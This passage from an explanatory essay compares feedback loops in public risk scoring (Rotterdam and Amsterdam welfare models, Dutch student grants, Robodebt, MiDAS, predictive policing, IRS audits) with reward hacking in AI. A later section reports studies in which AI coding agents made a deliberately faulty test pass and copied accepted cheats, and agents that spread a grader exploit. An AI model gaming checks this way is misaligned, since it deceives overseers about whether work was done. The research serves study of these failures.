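However, people have fewer occasions to report parents whose child is in foster care. Extra placements could therefore reduce later reports even if the children had been safe at home. Goldhaber-Fiebert and Prince dealt with this in Allegheny by counting new reports only while a child remained at home.

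Reports are also a noisy measure of harm. Allegheny County stopped predicting them for that reason, and in Larimer County the number of reports hardly changed while injuries fell. Grimon and Mills found that when teams had the score, new reports from the police, which tend to be reliable, fell by 12.5 per cent, while reports from teachers and other education staff rose by 7.6 per cent. Either change could be due to chance, but the difference shows how much a count of reports may depend on who makes them.

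Both stories can also be true, of different children. A model of this kind predicts how likely a placement is, not how much good it would do. Grimon and Mills make the same distinction about investigations, since a child may be at high risk but gain little from another visit, particularly if the agency investigated the family only months ago. Judging Northampton's tool depends on the children who entered care only because a supervisor saw the score. For them, the score led to the placements it predicted, which would have done some good if most of these children were in danger at home and serious harm if most were not. A model retrained on these placements would count both groups as correct predictions.

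## Benefit fraud detection: learning from the cases investigators chose

Checking a benefit claim largely determines whether anyone discovers fraud, but it does not cause the fraud, whereas a high risk score can help cause the foster-care placement it predicts. Like drug dealing, benefit fraud usually has no victim to report it, so agencies learn about it only through tip-offs and their own checks.

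An agency that uses machine learning to detect benefit fraud usually follows a cycle. Staff gather the files of claimants whom investigators have already checked and label each one "fraud" or "no fraud". Developers train a model on those files, and the model gives every current claimant a score. Investigators then check the claimants with the highest scores. When developers retrain the model, staff add the new findings to the old files.

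### What happens if one group gets twice as many checks

Suppose an agency pays benefits to two groups of 10,000 people, and 5 per cent of each group commit fraud. Investigators check 1,000 people in group A and 500 in group B, choosing at random within each group. They find 50 cases of fraud in group A and 25 in group B. Group A now has twice as much fraud on record, although the true rates are the same.

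Whether a model learns that group A is riskier depends on how developers treat the 18,500 people nobody checked. If developers count all of these people as honest, the fraud rate appears to be 0.5 per cent in group A and 0.25 per cent in group B. An agency that divides next year's 1,500 checks in proportion to those rates will again check 1,000 people in A and 500 in B, so it will never discover the mistake from its records. If developers leave the unchecked people out, the rate is 5 per cent in both groups and the model learns no difference between them.

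Leaving unchecked people out of the training data is not enough if investigators choose whom to check differently in each group. Suppose they check 1,000 people in group A at random, but choose 500 in group B by following up tip-offs, 30 per cent of which are right. They find 50 cases of fraud in A and 150 in B. A model trained only on the checked files will treat group B as six times as risky as group A, even though the true rate of fraud is the same in both.

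Further checks would correct this error. Investigators would visit more people in group B without a tip-off and find fraud in only 5 per cent of cases, and the next retraining would lower B's scores. Scores that are too low are harder to correct because, as with dropped child welfare reports, nobody visits to discover the mistake unless the agency also checks some people at random.

### Rotterdam: a model retrained on its own choices

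The best-documented example of the full cycle comes from Rotterdam, in the Netherlands. From 2017 to 2021, the city used a model built with the consulting firm Accenture to rank its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients. *Suspicion Machines Methodology*, by Braun, Constantaras and colleagues, describes how the newsroom Lighthouse Reports obtained the code and the finished model. The city refused to release the training data, but it sent charts of the data in a web file whose source code turned out to contain the real records, without names.

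The model used 315 pieces of information about each person, including age, language skills and caseworkers' comments on physical appearance. It combined 500 decision trees, each of which applied up to nine tests to a person's data. The training procedure fitted each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. The model gave each person a score between 0 and 1. Officials treated people with the top tenth of scores as high-risk and investigated about 1,000 people in an average year.

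The training files came from people the city had already investigated. About half of the files were labelled "fraud", whereas investigators found violations among only about 21 per cent of recipients chosen at random. The label was also broad. Recipients must report changes in their finances or living situation, and an honest mistake in doing so could count as a violation.

The training set included only 52 people under 27. This age group made up about 7 per cent of the welfare population, so a representative set of the same size would have included about 880. Yet age influenced the scores nearly three times as much as any other factor, and younger people scored higher. With so few examples, the model may have based this pattern on a handful of unusual cases.

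Rotterdam told the journalists that it had selected people for investigation at random, through the model, and through studies of a particular theme, such as all young men on welfare in one neighbourhood. The city added the findings from all three methods to the training data and retrained the model every year, so the model was learning partly from cases it had selected itself. Nobody measured the effect of this retraining. In Northampton County, researchers did measure how a score changed later placements, but they did not document any retraining on those placements.

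The available figures suggest that the effect was modest. The city's own evaluation found the model only 50 per cent better than random selection. If that means it found violations one and a half times as often, about 32 of every 100 people it selected would have had one. Half of the training files were labelled "fraud", a much higher share that the model's choices cannot explain. Tip-offs and themed investigations probably explain more of it.

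The number of files also suggests that the feedback loop was weak. The figures for under-27s imply a training set of about 12,700 people. The version that the journalists analysed was in use in 2020 and 2021, so it could have learned from about three years of earlier selections. At 1,000 people a year, these would have made up less than a quarter of the files. The training set also included only 52 young people, which is hard to reconcile with a strong loop. If earlier versions had also scored young people highly, investigators should have visited and recorded far more of them. But the earlier versions may have ranked people differently, since the city changed the set of facts several times.

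Braun and colleagues warn that targeting marginalised groups can reinforce biases in a "positive feedback loop". For Rotterdam, this loop is inferred from the system's design. The city withheld the fraud labels and did not reveal which people it had chosen at random, so the journalists could not test whether the model's errors had grown from one version to the next.

The model could do harm even without a feedback loop. When the journalists changed the training records to describe everyone as a migrant mother, the model flagged more than five times as many people as when they described everyone as a single Dutch man. Lighthouse Reports' *Inside a Fraud Prediction Algorithm* says that hundreds of people lost their benefits after Rotterdam began investigating high scorers in 2018. The city confirmed that it never used a program it had written to check whether certain groups were over-represented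 among high scorers.

### Amsterdam: a bias that changed direction

Amsterdam was much more careful. Its Smart Check model screened new welfare applications, and the city wanted it to produce fewer investigations, with a larger share ending in rejection. The model used 15 facts about each applicant, none of them gender or ethnicity, and flagged anyone who scored above 0.56. The city gave Lighthouse Reports its code and ran the journalists' tests on its own data.

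The label here recorded whether an application deserved investigation, which the city admitted was partly a matter of opinion. As in Rotterdam, the training data came from past investigations. More than half of these cases were labelled "investigation worthy", although staff normally flagged only about 7 per cent of people.

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts rechecked the ones it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged 17.7 per cent of all non-Dutch applicants and 13.7 per cent of all Dutch ones. It was also almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. Staff working without the model had shown no such bias against non-Dutch applicants, and if anything had wrongly investigated them less often than Dutch ones. A model trained on caseworkers' decisions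 does not necessarily have the same biases as the caseworkers.

By another measure, the same model looked biased against Dutch applicants. Forty per cent of the Dutch applicants it flagged did not warrant investigation, compared with 33 per cent of the other applicants it flagged. The city chose instead to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

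To do this, developers changed how much each past case counted in training. They gave more weight to Western applicants who had deserved an investigation and to non-Western applicants who had not, and less weight to the rest. This nearly closed the gap between Western and non-Western applicants, though it widened the gap between parents and people without children. Reweighting could not add the cases of people nobody had investigated or correct a caseworker's mistaken label.

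From June to August 2023 the model screened all incoming applications, this time with real consequences. The bias had reversed, and Dutch applicants were now more likely than non-Dutch ones to be wrongly flagged. Women were 22 per cent more likely than men to be wrongly flagged. The number of investigations went up, but they were hardly any better at finding problems. The city announced in November that it would shelve the model.

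There is no sign that feedback caused this. The pilot lasted three months, and the account by Lighthouse Reports does not mention retraining on the pilot's results. Investigations probably rose because the cut-off of 0.56 was too low for ordinary applicants, as developers had trained the model on data in which half the applications deserved investigation. The reversed bias is harder to explain, but it shows that a model's errors can shift soon after deployment without a feedback loop. Such a shift is therefore weak evidence of a loop unless the agency has also retrained the model.

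### Sweden: a review that ended early

Sweden's social insurance agency, Försäkringskassan, also used machine learning to choose people for fraud investigations. Lighthouse Reports (2024) and the newspaper Svenska Dagbladet analysed more than 6,000 people whom the model had flagged in 2017. The model selected too many women, migrants, people with low incomes and people without a university education. Among people who had done nothing wrong, members of these groups were also more likely to be flagged.

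This is good field evidence of biased selection, but a single year of data cannot show a loop. The Swedish data protection authority, IMY, took up the case in June 2025, according to Computer Weekly's *Swedish welfare authority suspends ‘discriminatory’ AI model*. IMY (2025) closed the case that November without further investigation because the agency had stopped using the model and did not plan to bring it back. The decision therefore does not establish whether the agency had retrained the model on its own findings.

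### Dutch students: a risk profile and a random sample

The Dutch student finance agency, DUO, pays a higher grant to students who live away from their parents. Some students claim it while still living at home, so DUO sends investigators to visit a small number of them. Between 2012 and 2023 it used a risk profile to help decide whom to visit. Algorithm Audit's *Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024), whose title means "preventing bias", gives the formula:

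risk score = R₁ × (R₂ + R₃)

R₁ depends on the type of education and ranges from 0.8 for university students to 1.2 for the lowest levels of vocational training. R₂ depends on the student's age and distance from their parents' home. R₃ is a correction based on the student's recorded ages and how long they have lived away from home.

Officials chose the criteria from experience and common sense, partly by looking for patterns in lists of students. In 2010 they set the weights using data on 934 students, but left no record of how they had selected those students. Algorithm Audit warns that the selection could have created a feedback loop. If officials had picked the students by hand, any group over-represented among them could have received too high a weight, and then too many checks for years afterwards.

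This loop would have run once at most, because DUO never retrained the profile on the results of its visits. DUO considered changing the profile in 2015 and reviewed it in 2018, but made no changes either time. The loop is therefore only a possibility inferred from the profile's origins.

DUO's case is valuable because the agency also visited students chosen at random. It found misuse among 3.6 per cent of 387 such students in 2014 and 3.8 per cent of 293 in 2017. Under its normal process, it found misuse in 38.9 per cent of cases in 2014 and 35.3 per cent in 2019, about ten times the rate among randomly chosen students.

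The profile does not explain all of the tenfold gain, much of which may have come from the staff's own research. Staff read the ranked lists, looked up students' addresses and housemates, and decided whom to visit. They were instructed to look for students registered near their parents, although the score already took distance into account. Students in the same postcode as their parents had scores 3.7 times the average, but were 8.3 times as likely as average to get a visit. The random samples supported some of the distance categories, but gave no consistent support for using education or age.

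*Automating Suspicion* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat random samples as ground truth when building risk profiles. Random selection removes bias in who gets checked, but an investigator still has to decide whether a student lives at an address. If investigators judge some households more harshly than others, a random sample will contain the same error.

### How much did the extra checks explain?

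DUO did not record students' ethnic background, so Algorithm Audit's *Addendum Vooringenomenheid voorkomen* (2024) used group totals that Statistics Netherlands later supplied to compare outcomes at each step. Students with a non-European migration background (they or a parent were born outside Europe) were twice as likely as students of Dutch origin to be rated high-risk. Staff then selected them for a check 6.2 times as often. They were also three times as likely to get a visit that found nothing wrong.

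The table gives approximate numbers for 2014, worked out from the addendum's percentages.

| Students with the grant | Number | Visited | Misuse found | Visits that found misuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-European migration background | 54,700 | 1,780 | 1,070 | 60% |
| All others | 193,900 | 1,030 | 170 | 16% |

Algorithm Audit describes a magnifying-glass effect, in which DUO recorded a lot of misuse in the first group largely because it checked that group too much. The numbers partly support this. Per student, recorded misuse was about 22 times as common in the first group as among all other students. Visits were about six times as common, which accounts for much of the difference. But each visit was also three to four times as likely to find misuse, which more frequent visits alone would not produce.

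The remaining gap may exist because misuse really was more common in the first group, because staff selected stronger cases from it, or because investigators were readier to find misuse when they visited these students. Algorithm Audit could not examine the last possibility. The random sample of 387 students is far too small to help explain the gap, because only about 85 of them would have had a non-European background and, at the average rate, only three of those would have misused the grant.

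Risk profiling harmed honest students in the Netherlands. *Auditing a Dutch Public Sector Risk Profiling Algorithm* (Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2025) reports that the profile scored more than 350,000 students. It also reports that in 2024 the government apologised for indirect discrimination and announced €61 million in compensation. Holstege, Jorgensen and colleagues point out that a simple rule can discriminate as seriously as a complex model.

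### MiDAS and Robodebt: fixed rules that did not learn

Two of the best-known failures in automated benefit checks also came from fixed rules. In 2013 Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, a system that could issue fraud accusations and heavy penalties without staff reviewing the case. The agency later reviewed about 22,000 of these fully automated decisions and found that 93 per cent were wrong.

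Part of the problem was that MiDAS could take the wages employers reported for a quarter and spread them evenly over the weeks, including weeks when the person had no job. This made it look as if people had hidden income while claiming benefits. The system then sent them questions, often through online accounts that they no longer used, and could treat a missing answer as grounds for finding fraud.

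Australia's Robodebt scheme made a similar mistake on a larger scale between 2015 and 2019. The government took a person's annual income from tax records, divided it by 26 fortnights, and compared the result with what the person had reported when claiming benefits. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and claimed benefits for the other half. Their annual income was A$26,000, so the formula assigned them an income of A$1,000 for every fortnight, including those in which they had correctly reported earning nothing. The government then demanded repayment unless they could prove the average wrong. In 2021 a Federal Court judge found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people.

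Neither failure depended on a feedback loop. Robodebt's false debts did not change its formula, so a person with the same records would have received the same bill in the first year as in the last. Retraining on better data would not have helped, because there was no model to retrain. The remedy was to stop using averages as proof of what people had earned in a particular week or fortnight.

The averaging does resemble a badly specified objective. Average income is a good proxy for fortnightly income if someone has a steady job, but many people claim benefits because their work is not steady. Average speed failed in a similar way in the motorway simulation, where it was a good proxy for short commutes until the agent parked cars on the slip road. But the agent found the situation in which its proxy failed by searching for a higher reward, while the Robodebt proxy failed without any search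 because the government applied it to the people for whom it was least reliable.

MiDAS's treatment of unanswered questions has the same weakness. Failing to reply was a poor proxy for intent to deceive, since people could miss a message for many innocent reasons. Sending the questions to accounts people no longer used was a separate administrative failure, which would have harmed people even if the rule for judging their answers had been sound.

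Robodebt as a whole also had a faulty measure of success. The Australian government introduced the scheme partly to save money, and false debts that people paid counted towards the savings just as genuine ones did.

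## Whether anything in these systems is rewarded for the loop

Robodebt's formula was not rewarded for the false debts that made the scheme look successful; if anyone benefited, it was the government. Engineers, by contrast, deliberately adjust a trained agent towards whatever earns it more reward. If something also pushes a risk model towards forecasts that reshape its own records, feedback loops and reward hacking have a common cause. Otherwise, they are similar only in that a score stops reflecting how well the system meets its aim.

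### Cheating or side effect

Laidlaw and colleagues treat feedback loops and reward hacking as the same failure when they cite the Oakland study as an example of harm from reward hacking. They give no argument for including it.

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, consider changes in a learner's input data caused by the learner's own behaviour. In their example, a news service scores its recommendation program on how well it predicts clicks. The program can score better by predicting more accurately, or by changing who visits so that clicks become easier to predict. They argue that the second is a form of cheating, since "the algorithm changed the task rather than solving it as intended". They attribute the fault to the specification, because the designers stated the goal but not which means were acceptable. They don't object to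 every such shift. A collision alarm that works well also changes its own data, because drivers brake and the predicted crashes don't happen.

Kehrenberg and colleagues argue that the study of performative prediction is not just Goodhart's law under a new name. They accept that the law covers some cases, such as a family that buys books after learning that a model of students' success counts the books at home. In that case the family, not the model, manipulates the measure, and in their navigation example of a congested road, nobody manipulates anything.

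El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) make a much broader claim in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*. They treat the proxy as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens when someone keeps only the options with the highest proxy values. If very large errors are common enough, most of those options have large errors, and pushing the proxy higher can lower the goal. In such cases, even if the proxy and goal have a 99 per cent correlation, it may not be safe to select more narrowly than the top 14 per cent. They suggest that this harmful effect may occur with almost any algorithm that modifies a complex environment, because feedback can produce extreme errors. They support that last step with a very simple simulation of one user and one recommendation program.

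*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the analysis without specifying what does the optimising, which could be a training algorithm or a hiring committee. Something must still favour options because they score highly, whereas a feedback loop might run without such selection.

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) divides reward hacking along similar lines. In what it calls the Goodhart regime, an agent shifts its effort towards whatever a fixed evaluation measures, as the boat did in the lagoon. In the Campbell regime, the agent puts some of its effort into making the evaluation a worse measure of its work. The paper presents its claims about the Campbell regime as conjectures. A patrol forecast also makes the police database a worse guide to crime, but it puts no effort into this.

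### Incentives that training can hide

Krueger and colleagues' main contribution is a way to test whether a learner will exploit its influence over its data. They say an incentive for a behaviour is present if the behaviour would improve the learner's score. The incentive is revealed if the learner, given enough capacity and training, would come to behave that way more often than chance, and hidden if it would not. It is pursued if the learner actually behaves that way.

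In the news example, there is an incentive to drive some readers away if their clicks are harder to predict than other people's. That incentive may be hidden from a myopic learner, which is adjusted only for its present score and not for later effects of its output. Even if the incentive is revealed, the learner may not pursue it, perhaps because it can't learn which articles would drive those readers away. A test that finds no sign of the behavior is therefore hard to interpret, so the researchers built two tests simple enough that they could expect a learner to pursue any incentive revealed to it.

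The first test asks for forecasts of two random numbers that each average zero. The best honest forecast is zero for both. But if the forecast for one of them exceeds 0.5, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers normally have a variance of 1, honest forecasting gives an average squared error of 1 on each, or 2 in total. A learner that always forecasts just over 0.5 for the one number raises its error on that number to about 1.25 but has no error on the other, so its total error falls by more than a third.

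The second test is a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the agent half a point more in the present round but lowers its reward in the next round by one point. An agent that always defects averages −0.5, compared with 0 for one that always cooperates. The researchers set the agent to count only its present reward, so the intended behaviour is to defect. Cooperating is the failure because the agent gives up reward now to improve its later conditions.

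Ordinary training algorithms passed both tests. The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which runs many learners at once and compares their scores at intervals. It replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, then slightly alters settings such as learning speed. The scoring rule stayed the same, but learners now often failed. Failures were more common in larger populations, where an unusual learner was more likely to appear, and when scores were compared more often, which gave the outer loop more chances to copy that learner.

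Plain training passes because of how it assigns credit. In the first test, each adjustment reduces the error on the numbers that have just appeared. Forecasting 0.6 instead of 0 increases that error, so training pushes the forecast back down. The benefit of the higher forecast appears a round later, when training adjusts the next forecast and gives the earlier one no credit. The outer loop copies whichever learner has the lowest error without tracing credit, so it can copy one whose earlier forecasts made its present task easy.

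Treutlein and Hudson, in *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, make the same point about forecasting systems in general. A model trained on historical data gains nothing by influencing outcomes, because the data are already fixed. But a search that compares learning methods by their total error in use would favour those that influence outcomes.

The coin whose bias depends on the forecast shows the difference. The stable forecast of 75 per cent has an average squared error of 0.188, compared with 0.183 for the overstated forecast of 83 per cent, so a search that compared the two on error would keep the overstated one. Proper scoring rules, which include squared error, normally make honesty the best strategy, but Chan (2022) found in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* that they can reward experts for manipulating the outcome when their forecasts affect it.

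Agents can fail even without an outer loop. Krueger and colleagues also tried Q-learning, a method that estimates the value of each move from past rewards, and 10 of 30 agents ended up mostly cooperating. An agent that is cooperating now has usually just cooperated, so the method credits the present move with a benefit that the previous one produced. This result required a contrived start, including an artificial memory of a bad result from defecting. Without it, every agent learned to defect.

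### Rotating learners between environments

Krueger and colleagues proposed a remedy called context swapping, which trains several learners in separate copies of the environment and moves each to a different copy after every round. If a learner gives up reward to improve its surroundings, the next learner to arrive gets the benefit, so the outer loop is less likely to copy the one that made the sacrifice. In both tests, swapping reduced failures to almost the level of plain training. The worst remaining case was a population of ten with selection after every round, where agents still cooperated up to 20 per cent of the time. With Q-learning, swapping eliminated the failures.

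It did not work in a more lifelike simulation of news recommendation, which had ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw came back more often. The researchers had built these effects into the simulation, so plain training changed the readership too. Adding the outer loop made predictions improve faster, but the readership and its interests also shifted faster, and interests changed more overall. Typically only one type of reader was left after a few hundred rounds.

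Context swapping had no significant effect on these shifts when the researchers combined it with the outer loop. They think the method was unsuitable because the copies of the environment diverged, so the best recommendations in one were no longer the best in another. Public agencies would probably face the same difficulty. Two counties already differ, and a model that has influenced one for a year may have made it less like the other.

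The news simulation also shows that a learner can change its data without any incentive to do so. Krueger and colleagues note that hiding an incentive does not prohibit the behaviour, which may still happen by accident. Yearly retraining on the latest files, as in Rotterdam, resembles the learners that passed Krueger and colleagues' tests. Passing means training does not favour a loop for its benefits, but a loop can still form.

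### Two districts with almost the same crime rate

An example from Ensign and colleagues helps to test how far such an accidental loop meets the definition of reward hacking. It has two districts, with crime rates of 10 and 11 per cent. Allocating patrols in proportion to crime would send 47.6 per cent of them to the first district and 52.4 per cent to the second, but the urn model eventually sends every patrol to the second.

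A police chief might reasonably judge patrols by incidents recorded per visit. An even split between the districts gives an average of 0.105, and the proportional split gives only a fraction more. Sending every patrol to the second district raises the average to 0.110. This proxy rises by nearly 5 per cent while the split goes from almost fair to completely one-sided, which fits the pattern in Skalse and colleagues' definition of reward hacking.

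However, the lopsided split arose because the officer followed the forecast's count of incidents, not because anyone chose it for its higher yield. If both districts had a crime rate of 10 per cent, every split would give 0.100 incidents per visit, yet the urn could still settle at 70 to 30 or 90 to 10. The loop would then distort the patrols without improving the proxy.

However, researchers also use urns to model reinforcement learning. Ensign and colleagues cite work from 1998 that used them to represent players with limited reasoning who learn a game by playing it repeatedly. In the policing urn, finding a crime adds a ball and makes that district more likely to be chosen again, just as a reward would. The mathematics doesn't show whether the ball is a reward or only a record of the crime. The urn therefore somewhat resembles a search, although it never compares one way of dividing patrols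 with another.

The aim causes a separate problem. In Skalse and colleagues' framework, a reward attaches to each action in each situation. Suppose a visit to the first district is worth a and a visit to the second is worth b. If a share x of visits goes to the first district, the average reward is

a·x + b·(1 − x)

This is a straight line in x, so it is highest when all visits go to the first district or all go to the second. If a equals b, the line is flat and every split is equally good. No values of a and b make 47.6 per cent better than every other share. Proportional patrolling is a sensible aim, but it can't be the "true reward" for a single visit. A designer who wanted it would have to reward the overall split, or make the reward depend on a running count of past visits.

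If the city wanted to find as many crimes as possible, the lopsided outcome would be correct, because in this model each patrol's chance of finding a crime doesn't fall as more patrols arrive. Ensign and colleagues defend proportional patrols by assuming that a city has exactly enough officers to stop all its crime, so that a proportional split would stop all of it. Few cities meet that condition. Whether the lopsided patrols are a failure therefore depends on the city's aim, which it may never have written down.

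### The four questions in three public services

The table applies the four questions from the start of the comparison to the evidence on real and simulated public systems.

| Question | Policing | Child welfare | Benefit fraud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does the proxy differ from the aim? | Greatly for drug crime, less for burglary | Yes: a removal depends partly on what the agency does | Yes: "fraud" can include honest mistakes |
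| Does the output change the data? | In simulations; no complete loop measured in the field | In Northampton, placements rose; in Larimer, no detectable effect | In Rotterdam, the city retrained on cases its model had selected; effect unmeasured |
| Does anything search for ways to raise the score through that change? | Not the forecast itself; possibly the people choosing it | No direct evidence | No direct evidence |
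| Does stronger optimisation make the harm worse? | Mixed results from simulations | Unknown | Unclear; simple fixed rules also did great harm |

The first two answers look much like reward hacking. A model can also appear more accurate because of its own effects, without anyone or anything aiming for that result. In *Performative Learning Theory*, Rodemann, Fischer-Abaigar and colleagues (2026) studied how well results for the people a model has already affected carry over to everyone else. They found that in the worst case this sample "deceptively fulfills" the predictions while the wider population does the opposite.

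The resemblance to reward hacking is weaker on the third question. Rotterdam's training procedure searched only for a better fit to existing files. The Northampton trial did not show that anyone had adjusted the model to raise placements.

The fourth answer also differs from the one for trained agents. In Pan and colleagues' experiment, more capable agents often did more harm. In Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, the outer loop increased the shift in readers only among learners with more than 60 per cent accuracy. Public tools show no such clear pattern. Crime forecasts in Bogotá missed the same districts whether they came from a PredPol-style model or a moving average, and the Dutch student grant profile was a short formula officials wrote by hand. These examples compare different methods rather than one method at increasing strength, so they are weaker evidence than Pan and colleagues'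 experiment. Still, they suggest that much of the harm came from the records and from how agencies used the scores.

### The agency as the optimiser

A search can also take place outside the software. Kehrenberg and colleagues compare choosing a model to a bandit problem, in which a player tries several slot machines to find out which pays best. Each model is a machine, and its accuracy in use is the payout. An agency that tried several models in turn and kept the most accurate would be doing by hand what Krueger and colleagues' outer loop did automatically.

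*Performative Power* (2022) applies the distinction between learning and steering to companies. A firm that chooses a model based on its results after deployment can gain by steering people towards behaviour that is easier to predict. It can gain more when it has more power over them, and child welfare agencies have a great deal of that power.

Suppose a county tries two models that are equally good at spotting danger. If staff never saw the scores, 38 of every 100 children rated "very high risk" by either model would enter foster care. When staff do see them, 45 enter care under the first model, whose scores they treat as near-instructions, and 40 under the second, whose scores they treat as advice. If the county keeps the model whose high-risk children enter care more often, it will keep the first, even though nobody involved wanted more placements. This example is an inference from how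 selection works and doesn't describe what any county has done.

Policing offers a documented case of a developer optimising a hit rate. In 2017 the National Institute of Justice, the research agency of the US justice department, ran a contest in crime forecasting. One of its two measures was the Prediction Accuracy Index:

index = (n / N) ÷ (a / A)

Here n is the number of crimes in the area the forecast picked out, N is the number in the whole city, and a and A are the sizes of that area and the city. A forecast that captures 10 per cent of crimes in 1 per cent of the city scores 10.

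Mohler and Porter note in *Rotational grid, PAI-maximizing crime forecasts* that most forecasting methods are fitted with a smoother statistical criterion and judged on this index only afterwards. Their method chose the size and angle of the map grid, along with a scoring function, to maximise the index directly. It won 9 of the 20 categories for the index. Mohler listed PredPol as one of his affiliations.

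Here someone with a stake in a policing product optimised a proxy, but not a feedback loop. According to Amstat News (2018), the contest used calls for service in Portland over periods of one week to three months. Unless police acted on an entry, its index could improve only through better predictions of those calls.

The same index could reward a loop in ordinary use. Suppose a forecast's boxes cover 1 per cent of a city and contain 10 of its 100 recorded crimes. If officers patrol the boxes and record two more crimes there, the boxes contain 12 of 102 crimes and the index rises from 10 to 11.8. A police force that chose between products using such records would favour forecasts that sent officers where they could easily record more crimes. This is also an inference, and it would hardly apply to a force that used only victims' reports.

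Lum and Isaac suggested that pressure on officers to make arrests could have a similar effect, but they did not measure it. Targets can also have the opposite effect. When the Los Angeles police downgraded violent crimes, the resulting records would make a forecast too low. So even where an agency does act as an optimiser, the effect on forecasts depends on which number its staff are trying to change.

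### Cheating that spreads through a shared record

Reward hacking can spread through a feedback loop. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 AI agents on programming problems in which one test required a wrong answer, so every correct program failed it. The instructions forbade agents from tailoring their code to the tests and told them to report any task they couldn't complete as specified. An agent counted as cheating if it made the faulty test pass, for example by writing in the wrong answer.

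Most of the experiments used one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. When its agents worked alone, 7 per cent cheated. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record of each teammate's previous code, labelled accepted if it passed the visible tests. In the first round, when the record was still empty, 33 per cent cheated. A follow-up traced the increase to one sentence in the team instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. Once the record contained an accepted cheat, 94 per cent of the agents who saw it cheated, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work. The agents' submissions then went into the record for the next round.

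This resembles the patrol forecast in that the output of one round becomes the input of the next. But the scoring rule did not change. The faulty test required the same wrong answer throughout, while the examples available to later agents got worse. The predictive models in Rotterdam took in their own results through retraining, but here every agent ran on a released model whose parameters stayed fixed.

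Cheating did not depend on acceptance either. In one experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat in the record still cheated. Vaid suggests that an accepted cheat acts as permission and that any working cheat provides a method. The results support both explanations, since agents copied the same code more often when it was marked as accepted in the record.

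Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each could see the code of six neighbours, with no labels. One planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, the share of cheats rose from 11 per cent to 30 per cent over three further rounds. When honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test, the share reached only 12 per cent. On a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. But among agents that continued to a new problem within one conversation, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first one's notes, the difference nearly disappeared.

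Models varied widely. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Vaid cautions that the ranking may depend on the setting, since another study found that an earlier Claude model copied teammates' cheats more often than an OpenAI model did. All the tasks were programming problems with one bad test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments.

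Import AI (2026), a newsletter, quotes DeepMind's account of 100 agents working together on 71 open problems, with no cheat planted in advance. After about an hour they had correctly solved 37. One agent then found a flaw in the automatic grader, and the exploit spread through a shared library of knowledge. Within 27 minutes the group had "solved" the other 34. Some agents were reluctant at first but adopted the exploit under competitive pressure.

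Retraining could make such a loop last longer. If developers trained the next model on work that a faulty check had accepted, the training data would include cheating labelled as success, much as banks record blocked applications as fraud. Vaid leaves open whether this would produce lasting misbehaviour in the new model.

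## Methods of detecting the two failures, and which carry over

Vaid could count the agents that cheated because the experiment contained a test that no honest program could pass. Agencies and developers rarely have such a test, so they must look for a failure without knowing where it is. Researchers studying public systems have developed their methods largely separately from those studying trained agents, though several of the methods rest on the same idea.

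### Random audits

The US Internal Revenue Service (IRS) audits some tax returns at random. *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (Henderson, Chugg and colleagues, 2022) explains that most IRS audits are "operational", meaning that they target returns that look wrong and cover only certain items. Under the National Research Program, the IRS instead draws about 15,000 returns a year at random within groups based on income and tax credits, and examiners go through each return almost line by line. The IRS fits its main risk model, DIF, only to the random audits, so the audits that DIF selects never become its training data.

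Operational audits would make poor labels. The IRS conducts about 70 per cent of its audits by post and generally disallows the item in question if the taxpayer doesn't reply in time. A model fitted to those results would partly predict who fails to answer letters, a weakness it would share with Michigan's MiDAS.

Elzayn, Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Disparities in Tax Audits*, used nearly 72,000 random audits to investigate a racial gap in tax audits. The IRS doesn't record race, so the researchers estimated it from names and neighbourhoods. Among people claiming a tax credit for low-paid workers, the IRS audited 3.00 per cent of Black claimants and 1.04 per cent of others for the 2014 tax year.

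A feedback loop could explain this gap, if heavy auditing of Black claimants had put more of their errors on record. To test other explanations, the researchers used the randomly audited returns to simulate different ways of choosing whom to audit. If the IRS had picked the claimants who truly underreported the most tax, it would have audited 0.74 per cent of Black claimants and 1.63 per cent of others, which reverses the gap. They then trained a model on random audits to predict only how much people had overclaimed in credits. It selected 2.84 per cent of Black claimants and 1.09 per cent of others, close to the real figures.

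None of that model's training data came from returns that an earlier model had selected, so a gap of this size can arise without a feedback loop. Elzayn and colleagues attribute much of the gap to the choice of proxy. The main IRS programme for these claimants looked for overclaimed credits, but the largest underpayments came from people who hid business income, and they were disproportionately not Black. The IRS keeps its selection method secret, so the simulated model is only a close approximation.

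Henderson and colleagues used the same kind of data to test what happens when a model learns from its own selections. They treated random audits from 2006 to 2014 as the population and let each method choose 600 returns a year. After two years of random choices, a "greedy" method always chose the returns with the highest predicted underpayments and retrained on the audit results. Each method also had to estimate the average underpayment across all taxpayers.

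| Method | Unpaid tax found | Average error in the estimate | Variation between runs (standard deviation) | Audits that found under $200 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | $43.6 million | 16.4% | 8.8 points | 36.5% |
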